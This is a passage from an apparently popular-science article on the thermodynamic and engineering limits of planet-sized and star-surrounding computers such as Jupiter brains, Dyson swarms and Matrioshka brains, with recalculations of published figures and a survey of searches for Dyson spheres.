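The pressure at the centre of a ball of constant density ρ is 2πGρ²R²/3. Setting this equal to the breaking pressure and solving for the radius gives

R = √(3P/2πG)/ρ = 3.43 × 10¹⁰/3,510 = 9.77 × 10⁶ metres,

which agrees with his figure of 9,760 kilometres. At 9,000 kilometres, Zeus would have a central pressure of 140 gigapascals, 85 percent of the limit. A lighter material would allow a larger ball. Halving the density doubles the greatest radius and quadruples the mass, at the price of longer delays.

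Diamond can withstand much more pressure than this estimate assumes. In 2021 Amy Lazicki of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and her colleagues used the lasers of the National Ignition Facility to squeeze diamond to about 2,000 gigapascals, 12 times Sandberg's breaking pressure. X-rays showed that the carbon kept diamond's crystal structure, although theorists had predicted that it would rearrange into a denser crystal at about half that pressure. Putting 2,000 gigapascals into the formula raises the maximum radius to 34,000 kilometres. That is an overestimate, because diamond becomes denser under pressure, and a denser ball of the same size has a higher pressure at its centre.

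The laser experiment lasted only billionths of a second, but a planet-sized computer would have to hold its shape for as long as it was in use. The team also compressed a plain crystal. A circuit, with its gaps, moving charges and layers of different materials, would fail at lower pressure, so the strength of diamond is a poor guide to how deep inside a planet one could work.

### Why wiring fills the machine

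The circuits in Zeus don't have to work at great depth, because the connections between them fill nearly all the volume. Sandberg divided the machine into nodes. Each node is a processor with its own memory and takes one step every picosecond, or trillionth of a second. He wanted a signal to cross a node within one step. Light travels 0.3 millimetres in a picosecond, so a node is a cube about 0.3 millimetres wide, with a volume of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres.

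Each node has 100 links to other nodes. Most run to close neighbours and take up little room, but one in a hundred runs to a distant part of the machine. This is a small-world network, in which a few long links are enough to connect any two nodes through a short chain of others.

Since every link joins two nodes, there is one long link for every two nodes. The straight-line distance between two random points on the surface of a ball averages 1.33 times the radius, or 12,000 kilometres for Zeus. Sandberg gave each link a cross-section of 10⁻¹⁴ square metres, making it a tenth of a micrometre wide. One long link therefore occupies 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ cubic metres. Each node's share is half of that, about 2,200 times the node's own volume. The wiring fills more than 99.9 percent of the ball, and the nodes form a layer 1,350 metres deep over the surface.

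He also considered putting the nodes in a central core or in clusters scattered through the interior. He chose the surface layer, which he called a cortex, because it uses space best, puts the parts that produce heat next to the radiators, and protects them from the pressure deeper inside. Under 1,350 metres of diamond the pressure is about 42 million pascals, less than half of that in the deepest ocean trench.

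The depth of the layer does not depend on the size of the ball. The length of the long links grows in proportion to the radius, so the number of nodes that can be wired together grows only with the surface area. Doubling the radius of Zeus would take eight times as much carbon but yield only four times as many processors. Smaller nodes would form a thinner layer, but the wiring would still limit them to about the same number.

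To fit in more nodes, a designer would have to make the long links fewer, shorter or thinner. Thinner links would be difficult to make. A strand a tenth of a micrometre wide is already narrower than the wavelength of visible light, even in diamond, which shortens the wavelength to between 0.17 and 0.3 micrometres. Light therefore spills out of one strand and leaks into the next. If the links had to be three times as wide, Zeus would have a ninth as many nodes.

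### Ten gigawatts for a whole planet

A warm surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, and Zeus also absorbs some heat from the 3-kelvin background of space. The difference is what it can get rid of:

4π(9 × 10⁶)² × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (4⁴ − 3⁴) = 1.0 × 10¹⁰ watts.

Erasing a bit at 4 kelvins releases at least 3.8 × 10⁻²³ joules. The machine can therefore erase at most 2.6 × 10³² bits a second, as Sandberg calculated.

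Ten gigawatts is the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. The Earth, which is smaller than Zeus, leaks almost 5,000 times as much heat from its interior. Fusing about 500 kilograms of hydrogen a year would supply the power. Keeping other heat away would be much harder. At Jupiter's distance from the Sun, sunlight would deliver more than a million times as much power to Zeus as its surface could radiate at 4 kelvins. In the comments on a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg suggested shading the radiators with a large reflector, and thought that the builders of a very cold machine would want to move it to the outer solar system anyway.

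Zeus could erase far more bits if it ran warmer. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of temperature, while the energy needed to erase a bit rises only in proportion to temperature, so the number of erasures per second rises with the cube. At 300 kelvins, Zeus could erase about 600,000 times as many bits a second. Staying cold reduces errors, however. A stored bit sits in an energy well of depth E, and the probability that thermal noise knocks it out is proportional to e^(−E/kT). For a well as deep as a molecular bond, about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, this factor is 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at room temperature and practically zero at 4 kelvins.

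Cold does not prevent errors from cosmic rays or faulty parts, and a cold computer can correct few of them. In one of Sandberg's examples, each cubic metre holds 10¹⁸ bits and each bit suffers one such error every million seconds. His formula gives a best working temperature of about 480 kelvins for this machine. At 4 kelvins, the heat from correcting errors would overwhelm the same machine if its radius exceeded about 800 kilometres. Zeus has eleven times that radius and stores its bits more densely, so it needs a much lower error rate, which Sandberg expected the shield to provide.

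### Checking the totals

The layer of nodes has a volume of 1.38 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. Dividing by the volume of one node gives 5 × 10²⁸ nodes. Sandberg's paper gives 5 × 10³⁷, a billion times more. That many nodes would fill Zeus 440,000 times. Confusing kilometres with metres when calculating a volume produces an error of exactly this size, although the paper doesn't show where the mistake arose.

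The table compares his figures with values recalculated from his assumptions. The storage figure assumes that nodes contain only memory, with the density of 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre he quotes for molecular devices.

| Quantity | Published figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Heat radiated | 10¹⁰ watts | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ watts |
| Bits erased per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 2.6 × 10³² |
| Nodes | 5 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
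| Links | 2.5 × 10³⁹ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Operations per second, one per node per picosecond | up to 10⁴⁹ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Storage | up to 10⁴⁷ bits | 7 × 10⁴⁵ bits |

With the corrected count of operations, at most one in about 200 million may erase a bit, compared with one in 2 × 10¹⁷ under the published count. Sandberg thought each node was likely to be a cluster of smaller processors, and wrote that his estimate of operations might then be too low by up to 12 orders of magnitude. The heat budget would stay the same, so the fraction of operations allowed to erase a bit would be even smaller.

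Zeus stores so many bits that, even if it used its entire heat budget to correct memory errors, it could keep up only if each bit flipped by accident no more than about once every 840,000 years.

The correction matters most for communication. Sending a bit through a noisy channel takes at least kT of energy, where T is the channel's noise temperature. Sandberg divided 10¹⁰ watts among 2.5 × 10³⁹ links and found that a link carrying a million bits a second would need a noise temperature below 10⁻¹³ kelvins (3 × 10⁻¹³ before rounding), which looks hopeless. With a billion times fewer links, the limit rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁴ kelvins. At 4 kelvins, each link could then carry about 70 bits a second, compared with one bit every five months for the original number of links.

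Seventy bits a second is still very little for a node that takes a trillion steps in that time, but two things could raise the rate. Sandberg expected the noise temperature of the optical links to be well below 4 kelvins, and a receiver can recover much of a signal's energy instead of turning it into heat. He guessed the loss would be a few orders of magnitude below the energy sent.

### What reversible computing can and cannot save

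Zeus depends on reversible computing, because otherwise almost every operation would erase a bit. But even a perfectly designed reversible machine has to erase some information. Error correction is irreversible because it turns several faulty states into one correct state. Contact with the outside world also leads to erasure, because the world changes unpredictably and a machine cannot always undo what it has learned. Sandberg notes that a planet-sized civilisation of software minds could ignore the outside world but would still have to repair damage.

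A machine cannot avoid noise completely either. In the 1980s Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls, whose collisions carried out logic without using any power. Bennett calculated that the shifting gravity of turbulent gas in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls within a few hundred collisions. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) repeats this calculation and adds that internal disturbances are harder to deal with than external ones. External disturbances enter through the surface, so they grow no faster than the area that carries heat away, while radioactive decay and other internal faults grow with the volume. In a large enough machine, these internal faults account for all the heat the surface can remove.

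Running a computer faster also makes it release more heat per operation. Hannah Earley, then a mathematician at Cambridge, proved this for a very broad class of machines in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022). Any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings is occasionally knocked into a wrong state, and correcting the error releases heat. When the contact is weak, the chance of an error grows with the square of the time since the last check, so checking twice as often halves the number of errors, but the Margolus-Levitin bound limits how often a machine can check itself. When the contact is strong, frequent checks don't reduce errors in this way, and the best design divides the work among as many slow parts as possible. In both cases the heat produced each second rises with the square of the speed, so the heat per operation rises in proportion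 to the speed.

Heat limits how the power of a reversible computer grows with its size. Suppose a machine has N parts, each running at speed f. It produces heat in proportion to Nf² and can shed heat in proportion to its surface area A. If N is proportional to the machine's volume V, then f can be at most proportional to √(A/V), and the total speed, Nf, can be at most proportional to √(AV). For a ball of radius R, this maximum grows as R^2.5, compared with R² for a machine that erases bits at every step. Doubling the radius therefore makes a reversible computer 5.7 times as fast overall, though each part runs at only 71 percent of its former speed.

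The derivation assumes that processors fill the volume, but in Zeus the wiring confines them to a layer of fixed depth, so their number grows only with the surface area. A larger Zeus would gain no more from its size than a conventional machine does, although it could still be far more efficient at any given size.

Sandberg's 1999 budget includes the heat of erasing bits and discusses the heat of communication, but leaves out the extra heat from computing faster. His post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* includes it. He puts the heat from quantum-dot logic at 61,787 watts per cubic metre and assumes, as Earley's result implies, that running at 3 percent of full speed cuts this by a factor of a thousand. For a machine that cools only by radiating from its surface, at the melting point of molecular matter, the maximum radius would then rise from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The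 larger machine would have a billion times the volume and perform about 30 million times as many operations per second.

By the same figures, Zeus's layer of nodes would produce 61,787 watts per cubic metre, or 8.5 × 10²² watts in total, over eight trillion times what Zeus can radiate. To get down to 10¹⁰ watts, the nodes would have to run about three million times slower. If full speed means one step per picosecond, the total would fall from 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second to less than 2 × 10³⁴. This is a rough estimate, since it applies a simple rule across a very wide range and the loss at 4 kelvins might be smaller. But it suggests that speed limits the design more tightly than erasure does.

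Pumping coolant through the machine would carry heat away faster, but the pipes take up room. By the post's formula, pipes in a ball of quantum-dot logic one kilometre in radius and running at full speed would leave only about half a percent of the volume free (the figure printed in the post is a tenth of a percent). At 3 percent of full speed, the pipes would fill only 14 percent of the volume. Zeus, which has its nodes near the surface, would gain more from larger radiators. Sandberg proposed a ring of huge radiator sails in orbit, connected to the ground by pipes.

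### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Engineers have only recently begun to build reversible hardware for sale. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Michael Frank started out in artificial intelligence in the 1990s but turned to reversible computing once he realised how much energy artificial intelligence would use. He built test systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but commercial chips continued to throw away the energy of each operation.

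An ordinary logic circuit charges a wire to represent a 1 and then drains the charge, turning its energy into heat. A reversible circuit sends much of that energy back to a resonator, which stores it for the next operation. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares the effect to a pendulum rather than a hammer.

The London company Vaire, where Earley is chief technology officer, has built a test chip called Ice River on this principle, with the power supply on the chip. In May 2025, Vaire said early tests showed that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but nobody outside the company had verified this (Kahn, 2025). Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple, using only adders and shift registers, which move stored bits along a row.

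Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, with data moving at 500 million cycles a second. If the factor is the energy used without recovery divided by the energy used with it, the adder saved 29 percent. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* gives a similar saving of around 30 percent and reports that Vaire's leaders call the test a proof of concept. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) also describes a promising component that needs further demonstrations.

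Zeus would need a far greater improvement. Its 10¹⁰ watts, divided among 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second, allow 2 × 10⁻³¹ joules per operation, about 500 trillion times less than a modern transistor releases each time it switches. An adder that saves 29 percent shows that energy recovery works, but not that engineers can recover all but a quadrillionth of the energy.

Erasure has come closer to the physical limit. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit, a single whirlpool of current, that flips using an estimated five times the Landauer limit. It works at −269 °C, almost exactly the temperature of Zeus. On Earth, refrigeration cancels much of the advantage, since even an ideal refrigerator uses about 70 joules to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a warm room. Zeus would need no refrigerator if its builders could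 keep it in the dark. At five times the limit, it could erase 5 × 10³¹ bits a second, or one bit for every billion operations at its full design speed.

### One large mind or many small ones

Critics of Jupiter brains often argue that the speed of light makes one giant computer worse than many small ones. A machine's memory grows with its mass, but signals take longer to travel between its parts as it gets wider. A designer who wants fast thought should therefore make each machine as small as possible and build more machines for extra capacity.

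Light takes 0.06 seconds to cross Zeus, which is 60 billion steps for a node that takes one step each picosecond. If one step is equivalent to a millisecond for a nerve cell, a message to the far side would take the equivalent of almost two years. Nodes on opposite sides would be more like two colonies exchanging letters by sailing ship than two parts of a brain.

Sandberg replied with his idea of a layered mind, in which fast local circuits do most of the processing and slower levels supervise. He argued that the slow top level of a much larger mind need not notice the delay and would feel as if it were acting in real time. People likewise feel that they consciously started actions that lower levels of the brain began several hundred milliseconds earlier. He also pointed out that people still feel they have a single mind after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the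 brain.

His later post applies this to groups. Small subsystems would stay synchronised internally and exchange messages on slower timescales. To such a civilisation as a whole, the outside world might seem to move at a convenient pace, even though its individual members are so fast that the world seems frozen to them. Light could cross Zeus about 17 times a second, fast enough for Zeus as a whole to hold a conversation with a human being.

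The reply shows that delay does not rule out a very large mind, but the evidence for it comes from brains a few centimetres wide. The fastest and slowest processes in a brain differ in speed by a factor of a few hundred. To span the factor of 60 billion in Zeus, a designer would need four or five such ranges end to end, and nobody has built or observed a mind like that. The surgical cases also support the opposite view, since experiments have found that the separated halves of a brain can act on different information without either having access to what the other has seen.

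If Zeus has to run three million times slower to stay cool, a signal would cross it in proportionally fewer steps. The crossing would take about 20,000 steps, equivalent to 20 seconds by the same comparison with nerve cells. The slower machine could more plausibly be considered one mind, but only because it computes much less than Sandberg hoped.

Heat also makes communication harder, independently of the speed of light. Earley (2020) studied reversible computers in the second part of *Engines of Parsimony*. Their parts drift back and forth at random, with a slight push towards the next step of the calculation. Two parts that need to exchange data are like two wagons on crossing tracks, each of which holds the other's barrier shut until it reaches the crossing. A wagon that arrives early can't wait, because waiting is not reversible. If the process ran backwards, there would be no record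 of when the wagon should leave. Usually it rolls back and has to try again.

If the push moves a part one net step forward in every b⁻¹ attempts, two parts exchange data only about once in b⁻² attempts. Earley's example of a working design is a ball one metre in radius, filled with molecular computers, with a b of about 0.4. Since b is inversely proportional to the square root of the radius, a ball the size of Zeus built in the same way would have a b of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Each part would then need about 7,000 attempts to take one step alone, but about 50 million to exchange data with another part. Communication would almost freeze, as Earley puts it, while independent work continued. She suggests letting only a few parts communicate at a time, so that each gets a larger share of the available energy.

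A planet-sized reversible computer would therefore work best on problems that divide into many separate pieces, which a swarm of smaller machines could handle just as well. It would have an advantage only on a task that needs an enormous shared memory and can tolerate slow access to it. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* reaches a similar view of how such machines would be used. It describes a Jupiter-sized computer as "tough" to build and an asteroid-sized one as far easier, and concludes that any planet-sized system would either compute reversibly or consist mostly of passive storage.

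## Computers built around a star

Zeus can shed only ten gigawatts because all its heat leaves through the surface of one cold ball. A computer made of many separate pieces scattered around a star avoids this limit. Each piece collects light from the star and radiates its own heat, so together they can use the star's full output. For the Sun this is 4 × 10²⁶ watts, or 40 million billion times what Zeus can shed. The drawback is that the pieces are much further apart than the parts of Zeus.

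### Dyson's swarm

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an old civilisation might surround its star with structures that catch nearly all the light. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* explains his argument that a civilisation growing by 1 percent a year becomes a trillion times larger in about 3,000 years, far more than one planet can support. The Sun has enough energy for this growth, and Jupiter has 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms of material. Taking Jupiter apart would need about 10³⁷ joules, as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years.

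A "Dyson sphere", as Dyson explained the idea, is a loose swarm of objects, each in its own orbit around a star. Many people picture a solid shell instead. If a rigid shell began to drift, nothing would bring it back before it hit the star, because the gravitational pulls between a uniform shell and a star inside it cancel out.

The amount of matter needed is large but not absurd. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimates that a layer one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take about as much mass as the Earth. He adds that a swarm could fill in over time without anyone planning it, as a growing forest closes into a canopy. So far, the solar panels in Earth orbit cover only about a tenth of a square kilometre and block roughly 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light.

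### Uranos

Sandberg's second design, Uranos, is a Dyson swarm that computes. It circles a Sun-like star at the Earth's distance from the Sun, 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. Its parts range from solar collectors hundreds of kilometres wide to microscopic devices that travel between parts to make repairs. The builders use all the matter in the solar system outside the Sun except hydrogen and helium, about 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms, or 28 times the Earth's mass, and 1 percent of it goes into the collectors.

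Sunlight at that distance delivers about 1,400 watts to each square metre. A surface that radiates the same amount outward settles at about 395 kelvins, or 122 °C. At that temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Sandberg gives Uranos a power supply of 3 × 10²⁵ watts, enough to erase 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ bits a second.

He also says the collectors turn 30 percent of the sunlight into useful power. But 30 percent of 4 × 10²⁶ watts is 1.2 × 10²⁶ watts, four times the figure he gives. That much power would allow 3.2 × 10⁴⁶ erasures a second.

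Sandberg makes a larger error when he compares Uranos with Zeus. He writes that Uranos can erase 10²² times as many bits, but his own rates, 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ bits a second for Uranos and 2.6 × 10³² for Zeus, give a ratio of 3 × 10¹³. The smaller ratio also matches his power figures. Uranos has 3 × 10¹⁵ times as much power, but it is about a hundred times warmer, so each erasure takes about a hundred times as much energy.

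Sandberg's processor and memory counts for Uranos also need correcting. He gives it the same nodes as Zeus, which weigh about 95 micrograms each, so 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms would make 1.8 × 10³³ nodes, not 10³⁹. At one step per picosecond each, they would take a total of 1.8 × 10⁴⁵ steps a second, not 10⁵¹. His 10⁵² bits of memory would need about one atom per bit. At the storage density he uses elsewhere, the same mass holds about 2 × 10⁵⁰ bits.

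Even so, Uranos has 35,000 times as many nodes as Zeus with only 16 times the mass, because its parts can signal to each other across empty space without solid wiring. By the corrected figures, Uranos could also erase four bits per node at each step. If its hardware ran at the Landauer limit and each node did one simple operation per step, it could therefore use ordinary, irreversible logic, whereas Zeus depends on reversible computing.

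Uranos does worst on delay. Light takes 17 minutes to cross the swarm, and the average delay between two distant nodes is 660 seconds, or 6.6 × 10¹⁴ steps. If one step is equivalent to a millisecond for a nerve cell, a reply would arrive the equivalent of over 40,000 years after the message was sent. Sandberg suggested that the swarm do the work that erases bits, while Zeus-like bodies orbiting further out serve as cold archives.

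### The best temperature for a shell

The Sun's output is fixed, so a computer built around it can erase more bits only by using less energy per erasure, which requires running colder. A larger shell is colder because it radiates the same power from a larger surface. The power radiated is proportional to r²T⁴, where r is the shell's radius and T its temperature, so at constant power T falls as 1/√r. The energy needed per erasure is proportional to T, so the number of erasures per joule rises as √r. Moving the shell four times further out halves its temperature and doubles the erasures, but requires 16 times the area.

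Sandberg argued that this gain must stop somewhere, because space itself is at about 3 kelvins. He treated the shell as the hot end of a heat engine and space as the cold end. The best possible engine between temperatures T and T₀ turns a fraction 1 − T₀/T of the heat into work, and this falls to zero as the shell cools towards the background. The number of erasures is therefore proportional to

(1/T) × (1 − T₀/T).

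Writing x for 1/T turns this into x − T₀x², a parabola whose peak is at x = 1/(2T₀). The best temperature is thus twice that of the background, or 6 kelvins. To find the radius, set the heat that the shell radiates, less what it absorbs from space, equal to the Sun's output:

4πr² × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (6⁴ − 3⁴) = 4 × 10²⁶,

which gives r = 6.8 × 10¹⁴ metres. This is about 4,500 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and 150 times Neptune's.

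At 6 kelvins, erasing one bit takes 5.7 × 10⁻²³ joules, so half the Sun's output would power 3.5 × 10⁴⁸ erasures a second. Sandberg's published figure of 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ is about 34 times too high.

He called the shell far too large to be practical because of the material and the delays. Spreading all 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms over it would leave 29 milligrams per square metre, equivalent to a diamond film about 50 atoms thick. That film would have to collect light, compute and hold its position. Light would take 52 days to cross the shell. By the same formula, a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would achieve one thirty-third as many erasures with one twenty-millionth of the area. Sandberg concluded that a feasible shell would either use most of its energy for cooling or beam its power to processors elsewhere.

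A designer could instead build a small, hot shell just above the Sun's surface. The cryptographer Nick Szabo proposed putting one inside the star, around its core. Such a shell needs little material, but erasing each bit takes more energy at higher temperatures.

### Bradbury's nested shells

Robert Bradbury, a programmer and longevity researcher who debated with Sandberg on the Extropians list, wanted to use the heat of a hot shell as well as its computing power. His Matrioshka brain has several shells, nested like the Russian dolls it is named after. The innermost runs on starlight, and each of the others on the waste heat of the shell inside it. In *Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (1999) put its power at about 10²⁶ watts and its mass at about 10²⁶ kilograms, essentially the output of a star and all the useful solid matter around it. He never submitted the essay for peer review, and it opens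 with a warning that readers should check it for themselves.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected that the parts of a Matrioshka brain would pollute each other with waste heat. He argued that a builder should instead use one very cold ball to compute reversibly and send its unwanted bits to distant sites for erasure. Bradbury (1999) replied in an e-mail to the list, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, that his shells radiate only outward, so each shell's waste heat powers the next. Each shell sits as close to the star as it can without melting, to keep delays short. Since materials fail at different temperatures, the builder can use titanium carbide or aluminium oxide near the star, silicon further out, and superconductors in the cold outer layers. The last shell radiates at or a little above the temperature of space.

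Bradbury thought the computers would probably weigh very little compared with their radiators and coolant. He cited a design by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler for mechanical logic that runs a billion cycles a second and gives off about 10¹² watts per cubic metre. No coolant could remove that much heat from a solid block, so he concluded that "it is impossible to construct a cubic meter of computronium" that would run for long. Even if one could, radiating the heat at 1,000 kelvins would take about 18 square kilometres of surface for each cubic metre of logic.

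Companies that want to put data centres in orbit face the same problem on a small scale. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Another company, Starcloud, calculates in its white paper that a square metre of black plate at 20 °C radiates 838 watts from its two faces, before allowing for the sunlight and earthlight it absorbs. The five-gigawatt station it proposes would therefore need at least six square kilometres of plate, less than half the area of its solar panels. Radiating heat in space is thus manageable at room temperature, but at 30 kelvins a square metre of the same plate would give off less than a tenth of a watt.

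Bradbury acknowledged that in shells colder than 50 to 100 kelvins, the radiators become so large that communication suffers. The table's figures for the Matrioshka brain are calculated from the Landauer limit, with the outermost shell at 30 kelvins. They are upper bounds because they assume the full output of the Sun and perfect conversion.

| | Uranos | Matrioshka brain with a 30 K outer shell | Sandberg's optimum shell |
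|---|---|---|---|
| Useful power | 3 × 10²⁵ W | up to 4 × 10²⁶ W | 2 × 10²⁶ W |
| Temperature | 395 K | 1,000 K or more inside, 30 K outside | 6 K |
| Outer radius (Earth–Sun distances) | 1 | 170 | 4,500 |
| Mass | 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg | about 10²⁶ kg | at most 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg |
| Bits erased per second | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Time for light to cross | 17 minutes | 2 days | 52 days |

If all of Bradbury's 10²⁶ kilograms went into the 30-kelvin shell, leaving nothing for the shells inside it, the shell would weigh 12 grams per square metre, about a seventh as much as office paper.

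### What the inner shells add

Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University who studies how to detect Dyson spheres, showed that using the same energy several times does not yield more computing at the Landauer limit, though intuitively it should.

He treats starlight as the hot end of the engine, at the temperature of the star's surface, and the shell as the cold end. A computer sends nothing out except heat, so all the energy that comes in must eventually leave through the shell's radiators, at the shell's temperature. If light arrives from a source at temperature T_in and leaves at T, the greatest number of erasures per second is

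(4/3) × (L/k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T_in),

where L is the star's output. The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy per joule than heat flowing into a body at the same temperature. Collecting this bonus would take very clever radiators, since an ordinary warm plate generates the extra entropy itself, in the act of emitting.

If a star at temperature T* is surrounded by a shell at T₁ and a colder outer shell at T₂, the inner shell contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T* and the outer one contributes 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. T₁ cancels in the sum, leaving 1/T₂ − 1/T*, which is what the outer shell would achieve alone. The inner shell only moves some of the work closer to the star. With imperfect engines, each conversion has losses, so every inner shell lowers the total.

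The result depends on computers that work at the Landauer limit, where halving the temperature halves the energy needed for an operation. Today's chips use so much more energy than this that the amount per operation barely depends on the temperature of the surroundings. For such hardware, computing capacity depends on how much work the shells can extract, and reusing the heat does help. Wright calculates that five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvins would together do work at 3.56 times the star's output, and infinitely many shells between the same extremes would reach 5.4 times. The total can exceed the star's output because the same energy does work in each shell on its way out.

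Nested shells therefore help only inefficient hardware. They can multiply its output by three or four, but this requires a 10-kelvin shell with 100 million times the area of the 1,000-kelvin one. The advantage shrinks to nothing as the hardware improves. Bradbury's other reason for layers, that different materials suit different temperatures, still holds, but it is an engineering reason and does not raise the limit.

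Wright also assumes that no shell sends heat back towards the star. This assumption needs justifying, because a surface that absorbs light well at some wavelength also emits well at that wavelength, back in the direction the light came from. Bradbury's proposal for one-way shells does not account for this. Wright addresses it with optical circulators, devices that send light along different paths depending on its direction of travel. He uses them to show that physics permits one-way shells, but does not claim that anyone could cover a star with circulators.

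Wright's accounting also changes the best temperature for the shell. Sandberg's engine loses power as the shell approaches the temperature of space, because the shell is its heat source. An engine that runs on starlight does slightly better as the shell cools. Wright leaves out the background radiation. When it is included, the number of erasures by a shell with ordinary radiators no longer peaks at 6 kelvins, but keeps rising as the temperature falls towards 3 kelvins and levels off at about 1.4 × 10⁴⁹ a second. This better describes a swarm of solar panels, which use sunlight directly instead of first letting it turn into low-temperature heat. The giant shell is still impractical, because cooling it from 6 kelvins to almost 3 would only double the erasures, while its size would have to grow without limit as it neared the temperature of space.

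### Small and hot

Wright's more useful finding is that adding matter to a shell brings diminishing returns. If the shell's mass is proportional to its area, its computing rate rises only as the fourth root of its mass. Doubling the mass raises the rate by 19 percent, and it takes 16 times the mass to double the rate. A civilisation that found materials hard to obtain would therefore build a fairly small sphere and accept that it ran warm.

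If the hardware can survive 1,000 kelvins, the shell could sit at about 0.16 of the Earth's distance from the Sun, well inside Mercury's orbit. It would need a fortieth as much material as a shell at the Earth's distance and could still erase about 35 percent as many bits. Light would cross it in under three minutes. If little matter is available, the best place is even closer, at less than twice the star's radius, where no known solid would survive.

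The hot design is more prone to thermal errors. For a bit held by a molecular bond, the thermal error factor, which was practically zero in Zeus, is 10⁻⁸ at 395 kelvins and 7 × 10⁻⁴ at 1,000 kelvins. A very hot shell might use most of its erasures to correct errors in its own memory. Wright's limit includes those erasures, so it overstates the useful work of a hot machine more than that of a cool one.

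A swarm also loses some light, because objects in random orbits shade one another and leave gaps. Wright finds that the best swarm would have enough material to cover the star about twice over if spread evenly, but would still let some light through. Its performance would be within a small factor of a perfect shell's, according to his formulas.

### Computing in the wind of an ageing star

Dismantling planets takes a lot of time and resources, but some stars shed usable material on their own. In a 2021 working paper, the astronomers Greg Laughlin of Yale and Fred Adams of the University of Michigan, with two colleagues, proposed computing with the dust of a star near the end of its life. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes the idea. After its red-giant phase, a star of less than nine solar masses burns helium and hydrogen in layers around a dead core.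 It swells, pulsates, and blows off a wind in which carbon-rich dust condenses over thousands of years. The team imagined a civilisation turning this outflow into a vast computer whose parts form near the star and drift away. They called it a black cloud, after the intelligent gas cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel.

The design has some physical appeal because the star has already lifted the material out of its gravity, and the wind would cool the processors as it carried them outward. At a typical speed of 10 kilometres a second, a grain travels about 2,100 times the Earth–Sun distance in a thousand years. Around a star as bright as 5,000 Suns, it would by then have cooled to about 50 kelvins. But the machine never stops spreading out, so signal delays between its parts grow throughout its life. Its builders would also have to make dust grains assemble themselves into working processors in flight.

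The reason for building such a computer is less convincing than the physics. Laughlin's team estimated that artificial computing used about two ten-millionths of the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, and that at the current rate of growth it would need all of it in roughly a century. That would require doubling the power supply for computers every four and a half years, 22 times in a row. The Sun's own dusty wind would come too late to help, since it is more than seven billion years away. A reader of the blog made much the same point and preferred an ordinary Dyson swarm, which a civilisation could start at once and enlarge as needed. The working paper also estimates that computers could become more than ten million times as efficient, so their energy use might not grow as much.

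### Looking for the heat

Superminds around other stars would be hard to hide. They have to radiate as much energy as they take in, so a star inside a complete swarm would look dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. In his original paper, Dyson proposed searching for such objects. He also warned that ordinary stars wrapped in dust would look similar, and that infrared light alone could not prove that anyone had built a structure there.

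The Earth's atmosphere blocks or drowns out most of this light, so a full search needs a space telescope. Only three have mapped the whole sky at the right wavelengths. The physicist Richard Carrigan carried out the first thorough search, using data from IRAS, a satellite launched in 1983. IRAS could have detected a complete sphere around a Sun-like star up to about 300 parsecs (1,000 light years) away. Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008) reports that he was left with seventeen candidates, none of them convincing. Later searches used WISE, a more sensitive satellite. In 2015 a team that included Wright examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which civilisations could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat.

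In 2024, Matías Suazo of Uppsala University and colleagues combined WISE data with two other surveys, checked about five million stars, and kept seven as candidates, all small red stars. Within weeks, Tongtian Ren and colleagues at the University of Manchester pointed out that three of the seven lay almost exactly in line with radio sources. The extra infrared light probably came from a dusty galaxy far behind each of the three. In 2025, sharper radio images of one candidate supported this explanation. No search has yet confirmed a Dyson sphere.

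These searches can mainly detect warm spheres. A shell at 395 kelvins glows most strongly at a wavelength of 7 micrometres, near the middle of WISE's range, which ended at about 22 micrometres. The outer shell of a Matrioshka brain at 30 kelvins would glow most strongly near 100 micrometres, and Sandberg's 6-kelvin shell at about half a millimetre. Scharf and Witkowski therefore suggest that nested computing structures might appear as unusually cool sources in the far infrared, where surveys so far have been much less sensitive. The small, hot spheres that Wright considers the best use of matter would be the easiest to see, and they are rare or absent among the stars already searched.

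## Computers made of white dwarf or neutron star matter

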